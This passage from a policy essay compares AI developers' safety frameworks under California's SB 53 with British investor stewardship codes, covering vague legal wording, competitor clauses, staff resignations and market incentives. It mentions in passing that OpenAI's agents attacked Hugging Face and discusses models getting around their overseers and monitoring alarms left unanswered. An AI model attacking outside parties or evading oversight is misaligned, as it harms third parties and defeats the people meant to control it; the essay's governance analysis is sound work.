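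Companies have good reasons to keep two documents. The laws define the risks differently from how the companies do, and a company may want to describe experimental safety measures without making each one a legal duty. OpenAI gives similar reasons for keeping its Preparedness Framework. But having two documents also lets a company put its most demanding promises in the one that the state can't directly enforce.

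OpenAI's two frameworks differ in several places:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Most dangerous hacking ability | "Critical" | "Tier 3", with a very similar definition |
| Development of such a model | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | May continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
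| Release | Only with safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Loss of control | No separate category | A category with three tiers |
| Careless competitors | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, under conditions | No such exception |

The legal framework is better in some respects. It covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, and has no competitor clause. It also commits OpenAI to publish a record of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Without this record, outsiders have to compare old and new versions line by line to find out what a company has removed.

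But the legal framework is vaguer about what OpenAI must do when it finds a danger. Nolan and Forlini report that each tier carries different safeguards, but the framework doesn't list any by tier. OpenAI says it tailors its measures to the model "as appropriate". It "may" ask outside experts for help, and its risk assessments "may" take place during development. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, but it doesn't promise to do so again.

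The legal framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting around its overseers. The voluntary framework has a rule on halting development, so it deals more directly with the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened.

Anthropic's compliance framework has some equally general wording. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in safety frameworks, examined the February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy and found related language in the second version of the compliance framework. Anthropic writes there that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", but doesn't say how often they are tested or who reviews them. In its voluntary policy, by contrast, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months.

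*Silent Revision* also found that the rewrite removed a commitment to delete model weights. In its announcement, Anthropic said it was dropping hard commitments of this general kind but did not mention this one.

In December 2025, Anthropic predicted that SB 53 would ensure companies couldn't abandon their safety commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. Two months later, it dropped its promise to pause. It did so openly, but the promise was in a policy that Anthropic had just described as voluntary. Even if the promise had been in the framework SB 53 requires, the company could have removed it by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

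### Why a company might promise less

Suppose one developer writes in the framework the law requires that outside experts will test every new model for six weeks before release. Another writes that it will carry out "appropriate testing, which may include external experts". The first developer's experts stop after five weeks because two fall ill, and it releases the model on schedule. The second developer does no outside testing at all. California could seek a fine from the first developer but would struggle to show that the second had broken its framework.

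A lawyer advising either company would probably recommend the second version. Companies had this incentive before SB 53, since vague promises also helped them avoid embarrassment. But the law adds a fine and makes a company's lawyers more likely to write the document. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the legal framework.

The law could also discourage companies from admitting minor failures. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Under SB 53, a similar admission about a framework the law requires could be evidence of a violation. A company is not allowed to lie about its compliance, but it has less reason to volunteer that it missed a deadline.

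It is too early to say how much these laws have weakened companies' promises. OpenAI's voluntary framework already contained plenty of cautious wording, and its legal framework added risks that the voluntary one had left out. A $1 million fine is also small enough that a company might accept the legal risk to have a clear policy that reassures its customers. Still, when OpenAI wrote a new document for regulators a few months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it left out the rule on halting development.

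A legislature can reduce this incentive by setting a minimum that applies to everyone. If the law required six weeks of outside testing, a developer couldn't escape the duty by leaving it out of its framework. But a fixed rule might soon be out of date, or might require six weeks of useless tests. The European approach is a compromise in which companies write their own frameworks but the Commission can decide that one is inadequate. Its success depends on the Commission having enough skilled staff to argue with companies that know their models much better.

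Standard wording could become a problem even with a capable regulator. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework, based mainly on the European code, with example language. This helps smaller developers and makes frameworks easier to compare. It also lets a company produce a respectable document before it has worked out what it would do with a dangerous model, much as investment firms can copy each other's statements about the Stewardship Code.

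Companies may come to prefer stricter rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request isn't strong evidence that OpenAI changed its mind, because it had good reason to repair its reputation a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But a company that has just paid for better monitoring also benefits if its competitors have to pay for it too, and a framework that each company writes for itself can't require that.

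## How AI developers differ from institutional investors

OpenAI could gain from a stricter California law because its competitors would have to obey it too. An asset manager has much less reason to care how well its rivals oversee the companies they own. This is one of several differences that could make the history of stewardship codes a poor guide to AI.

People in AI have already borrowed ideas from finance. Demis Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on FINRA, and the 2026 White House accord resembles the way large companies oversee their accounts. In both arrangements, a professional checks the company. Under comply or explain, readers do the checking, and one clause of the Seoul commitments comes close to this approach. In AGORA's copy of the text, each company agrees to explain "how, if at all" it involves outsiders in assessing its risks and its adherence to its own framework.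 A company can answer "not at all" and keep its promise, so the clause helps only if somebody thinks less of the company for that answer.

### Promises about one's own work

An investor that signs a stewardship code promises to oversee other companies, whereas an AI developer makes promises about its own work. This makes a developer's promises easier to judge in one respect. An investor with 1% of the votes may press a board for years and fail through no fault of its own. Anthropic can stop a training run without anyone else's consent, so if it promised to stop one and carried on, it would be responsible for breaking the promise.

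However, outsiders see very little of what a developer reports on. When an asset manager reports a constructive meeting with a supermarket, the supermarket's chair was there too and may remember it differently. In 2022, the chairs of Britain's largest companies did give a different account of such meetings, complaining of box-ticking. But if a developer runs a safety test badly, often only its own staff know. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several kinds of AI governance, finds that developers' voluntary commitments combine "the highest capability asymmetry" with "the weakest institutional design". This means that the companies can do far more than the people who might oversee them, and those people have few rules to help them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed outside audits, verification and common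 standards because of such problems with self-governance.

The older British code for company boards is a closer parallel than the Stewardship Code, because companies under it explain their own conduct, as AI developers do. Companies stopped giving one person the jobs of chairman and chief executive, a change anyone could check, but some claimed full compliance when they had departed from the code. By that precedent, a developer's claim to have appointed an outside auditor deserves more trust than its claim to have tested a model thoroughly, which is harder to check.

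### What restraint costs

An asset manager that does no stewardship gives up very little, £500 a year in the earlier example of a successful engagement. But a developer that holds back a model can lose customers. Suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion a year and delays a model for three months while a rival sells an equally good one. If 5% of its customers' spending moves permanently to the rival, the developer loses $2 billion a year in revenue.

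Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every frontier developer spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging. On this point, the comparison with investors makes AI developers look easier to influence than they are. An investment manager that neglects stewardship out of indifference may improve if the FRC gives it a bad grade or a client asks an awkward question, but an AI developer would not give up $2 billion a year for a better grade.

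But developers also have more to lose from carelessness. An asset manager whose poor oversight lets a company decline loses only a small part of its fees. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had to halt training, repair its systems and answer subpoenas. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted only weeks, and neither company lost its place among the leaders, so the delays are weak evidence of what either would do if a pause threatened its position.

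### A few rivals

AI developers are much easier to watch than institutional investors. In January 2026, the UK code had 197 asset managers, 75 asset owners and 19 service providers as signatories, according to the FRC. The Seoul signatories had published only twelve safety frameworks by then, few enough for one small team of researchers to score them all in detail.

The small number of leading AI developers also makes it easier for them to copy each other's retreats. A developer can justify a retreat by pointing to a particular rival, whereas one manager's poor report on a list of 197 gives the others no excuse. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in October 2024, OpenAI added a competitor clause six months later, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, states in *The path for federal frontier AI governance*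 that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. The order of events is consistent with companies matching each other, though each may have had its own reasons.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) offers a theoretical way to stop such promises from unravelling. It uses game theory to model developers racing for supremacy, who can each act safely or take risks. Penalising everyone who takes risks can leave society worse off, because some of those risks are worth taking. The paper's alternative lets developers choose whether to make a binding agreement to act safely, and penalises only those that break it. In a short race, this arrangement benefited society in every scenario the model covered, whether other developers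 or an institution imposed the penalty.

Real AI commitments are voluntary, as in this arrangement, but breaking them carries very little penalty. Developers have no established way to punish one another for a broken safety promise, and Benton warns that companies that agreed to joint restraint would currently risk antitrust liability. An institution would probably have to impose the penalty instead, but California's fines are too small to outweigh the gain from winning a race.

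### Sudden harm

Bad stewardship usually does harm slowly. A poorly supervised company earns a little less than it could have, and its shareholders' pensions are slightly smaller. Britain published a code in 2010, found that it produced boilerplate and tried a different one in 2020, and the ten-year delay cost most savers very little.

David Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. After resigning, he wrote in *The Atlantic* in October that "the time for trial and error is over", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.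 OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

A good record is also weaker evidence of safety when failures are rare and severe. Suppose one developer's safeguards have a 5% chance of failing catastrophically in any year, and another's have a 1% chance. The riskier developer still has a 77% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for five years (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), compared with 95% for the safer one. If neither has a catastrophe in that time, an outsider could hardly tell from their records which is safer. An investor holds hundreds of meetings and casts thousands of votes over five years, so its clients have much more evidence to judge it by.

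Sudden failures at least get noticed. A stewardship report with little substance seldom makes the news, but the Hugging Face attack led to an outside investigation and a lawsuit within four months. Companies and governments can learn a lot from such incidents, as long as the early ones are small enough to recover from.

### Rules that change every few months

The FRC took fourteen months to go from consulting on the 2026 code to bringing it into force, and reached more than 1,500 people through dozens of events during that time. Anthropic, by contrast, published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026.

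Revising commitments quickly has advantages in AI, where models soon become too capable for existing tests to measure. Six years passed between the last two British stewardship codes, and a capability threshold left unchanged for that long would probably be useless for most of that period.

Frequent changes make reports harder to compare. A client could compare a manager's 2022 report with its 2021 report because both covered the same twelve principles. Someone comparing two of Anthropic's Risk Reports first has to check whether any threshold changed between them.

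Who makes the changes matters even more. Asset managers can lobby the FRC but can't rewrite its code, whereas an AI developer usually writes the standard it has to meet. Requiring Anthropic to get an outside body's consent before dropping its promise to pause would not have stopped it from updating its tests every few months.

### Whether pension funds used the reports

There is patchy evidence that British asset owners acted on what managers reported. The FRC's *Use of stewardship reports* (2022) shows that, twelve years after the first code, the FRC was still recruiting pension funds, insurers and investment consultants for a project on how they used managers' reports. Alpha FMC, a consultancy to investment firms, found in *The good, the bad, the ugly* that many firms felt they were "writing for the FRC" to get on the list, rather than for their clients.

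Clients and their advisers seem to use the list. The pension consultancy LCP tracks whether managers are on it. Its *RI Survey* (2024) reports that 69% of surveyed managers were signatories in July 2024, up from 45% in 2022. LCP concluded that more managers had demonstrated good approaches to stewardship, although the FRC judges only how managers report.

Several asset owners told Tilba and colleagues that they go further and now score their managers' engagement, some with traffic lights. A manager that hasn't responded to a concern gets red, one with an ongoing concern gets amber, and one that has dealt with the concern, or never raised any, gets green. This is much closer to what the code's designers had in mind. But all of these owners had applied to sign the code themselves, so they were probably more attentive than most. A red rating also changes little if the owner keeps the manager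 anyway because its fees are low.

The number of asset owners on the list grew from 38 of 199 signatories in 2022, according to IPE, to 75 in 2026, according to the FRC. That is encouraging, though an owner that promises, by signing, to supervise its managers may still do it badly.

Managers value their place on the FRC's list of signatories. Sustainable Investor's *Four fifths of UK asset owners meet new stewardship criteria* reports that Schroders, a signatory for more than a decade, was "frustrated" when the FRC left it off the 2021 list. Schroders blamed the formatting of its application rather than the substance. It is harder to say how much business a manager loses when the FRC refuses it. A good test would compare how much new business the refused and accepted managers won in the year after the 2021 decisions. Scottish Widows in Britain and GPIF in Japan show that a large client can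 make demands, but we can't infer from these two how other clients behave.

### Customers, shareholders and insurers

An AI developer's customers have even less reason to read its safety framework than a pension fund has to read its asset manager's stewardship report. If a pension fund tolerates a bad manager, its own members eventually lose money. A business that buys an AI coding assistant cares whether the assistant leaks its data or deletes its files, but if the same model helps someone make a pathogen, nearly all the harm falls on other people.

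AI developers' shareholders are in a similar position to the bank shareholders who worried Walker. They receive the profits if a developer wins the race, and limited liability protects them from much of the losses if it causes a disaster. But the largest index funds own shares in most big listed companies, including several AI developers, and would lose money if a disaster hurt the whole economy. Many of them have signed the UK code, whose principle on well-functioning markets gives them a reason to ask developers about their safety frameworks, which would take little effort. Stock market listings also lead companies to disclose information, as Anthropic did in its November filing. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a six-week delay, but that is little evidence of how shareholders would view a six-month one.

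An insurer that covered a developer's liabilities might read its safety framework more carefully, because the insurer would lose money if the safeguards failed. It could also charge careless developers more. This could work for ordinary accidents, but the worst disasters that safety frameworks cover would cost far more than an ordinary liability policy pays. A developer that would go bankrupt long before paying for such a disaster also has little reason to insure against it.

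Governments have more power than any of these groups. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", which is hard to reconcile with Trump's promise in September not to limit AI development. If the claim is true, American officials have constrained AI developers more than a British pension fund could constrain a fund manager. But unspecified criteria give a company no guidance on how to improve its framework.

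### Staff who resign

Employees of AI developers have acted more visibly than customers or shareholders. Employees can compare what the company wrote with what it did, which a pension fund can't do with its asset manager.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and had moved from OpenAI earlier that year in search of a more cautious company, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). In his resignation thread, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tried to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling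 with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A fund manager's head of stewardship would probably not be so frank about an employer.

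OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, but they soon failed again, according to a summary of Robinson's essay in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The monitoring system raised an alarm, but nobody stopped the training run for two and a half hours. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dealing with such alarms already applied to this run, the company missed it by about two hours. Robinson concluded that the pressure for safety must come from outside the company.

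Resignations have a weaker record of changing what companies do. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* lists departures beginning in May 2024 with Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future superintelligent systems. OpenAI dissolved that team, and Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for advanced AI, left in October. OpenAI still added its competitor clause the following April. The threat of more departures may have contributed to OpenAI's pause in August 2026. Anthropic announced its own delay less than three months after Coxon resigned, but Amodei attributed the delay to the need for security work.

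On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026). He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that the companies' safety work was failing to slow the race enough because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model. He accepted that chief executives face real pressure from shareholders and competitors, but rejected the argument that each company must win the race because only it can be trusted. Bengio has an interest in the matter because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to hire such staff. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

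If the most worried employees follow his advice and leave, the least worried ones will run the safety tests. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped because they expect less conscientious people to replace them. His own move to METR partly solves this problem, because he will still assess the risks of frontier AI without working for a developer. But METR depends on cooperation from the companies and their staff, who may have become more guarded since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

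### Indifference and rivalry

These differences support a serious argument that stewardship codes are the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. Asset managers neglected stewardship because they had little reason to care about it. Many people at AI developers care intensely about safety but keep developing AI because they think a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. Better reports and more attentive clients can counter indifference, but they don't remove this competitive pressure. Partial success also achieves less in AI. If two-thirds of asset managers do their job, most companies get reasonable oversight, but if four of six developers hold back a dangerous kind of model and the other two release it, the public still faces the danger.

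The argument is largely right about motives, but it leaves out how much a race depends on information. A developer that would slow down if its rivals did has to know whether they have, and it can't learn that from a framework full of "may" and "as appropriate". Benton similarly doubts there will be enough political will to restrain developers while outsiders can't see what is happening inside them. A company afraid of losing its lead also has at least as much reason to write vaguely as one that doesn't care, so fifteen years of experience with vague stewardship reports is still useful.

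Some investors also had more to lose than a small fee. Japan's 2014 code hardly changed the votes of trust banks that lent to the companies whose shares they held. Those banks risked one customer's business, far less than a frontier developer would risk in a long pause.
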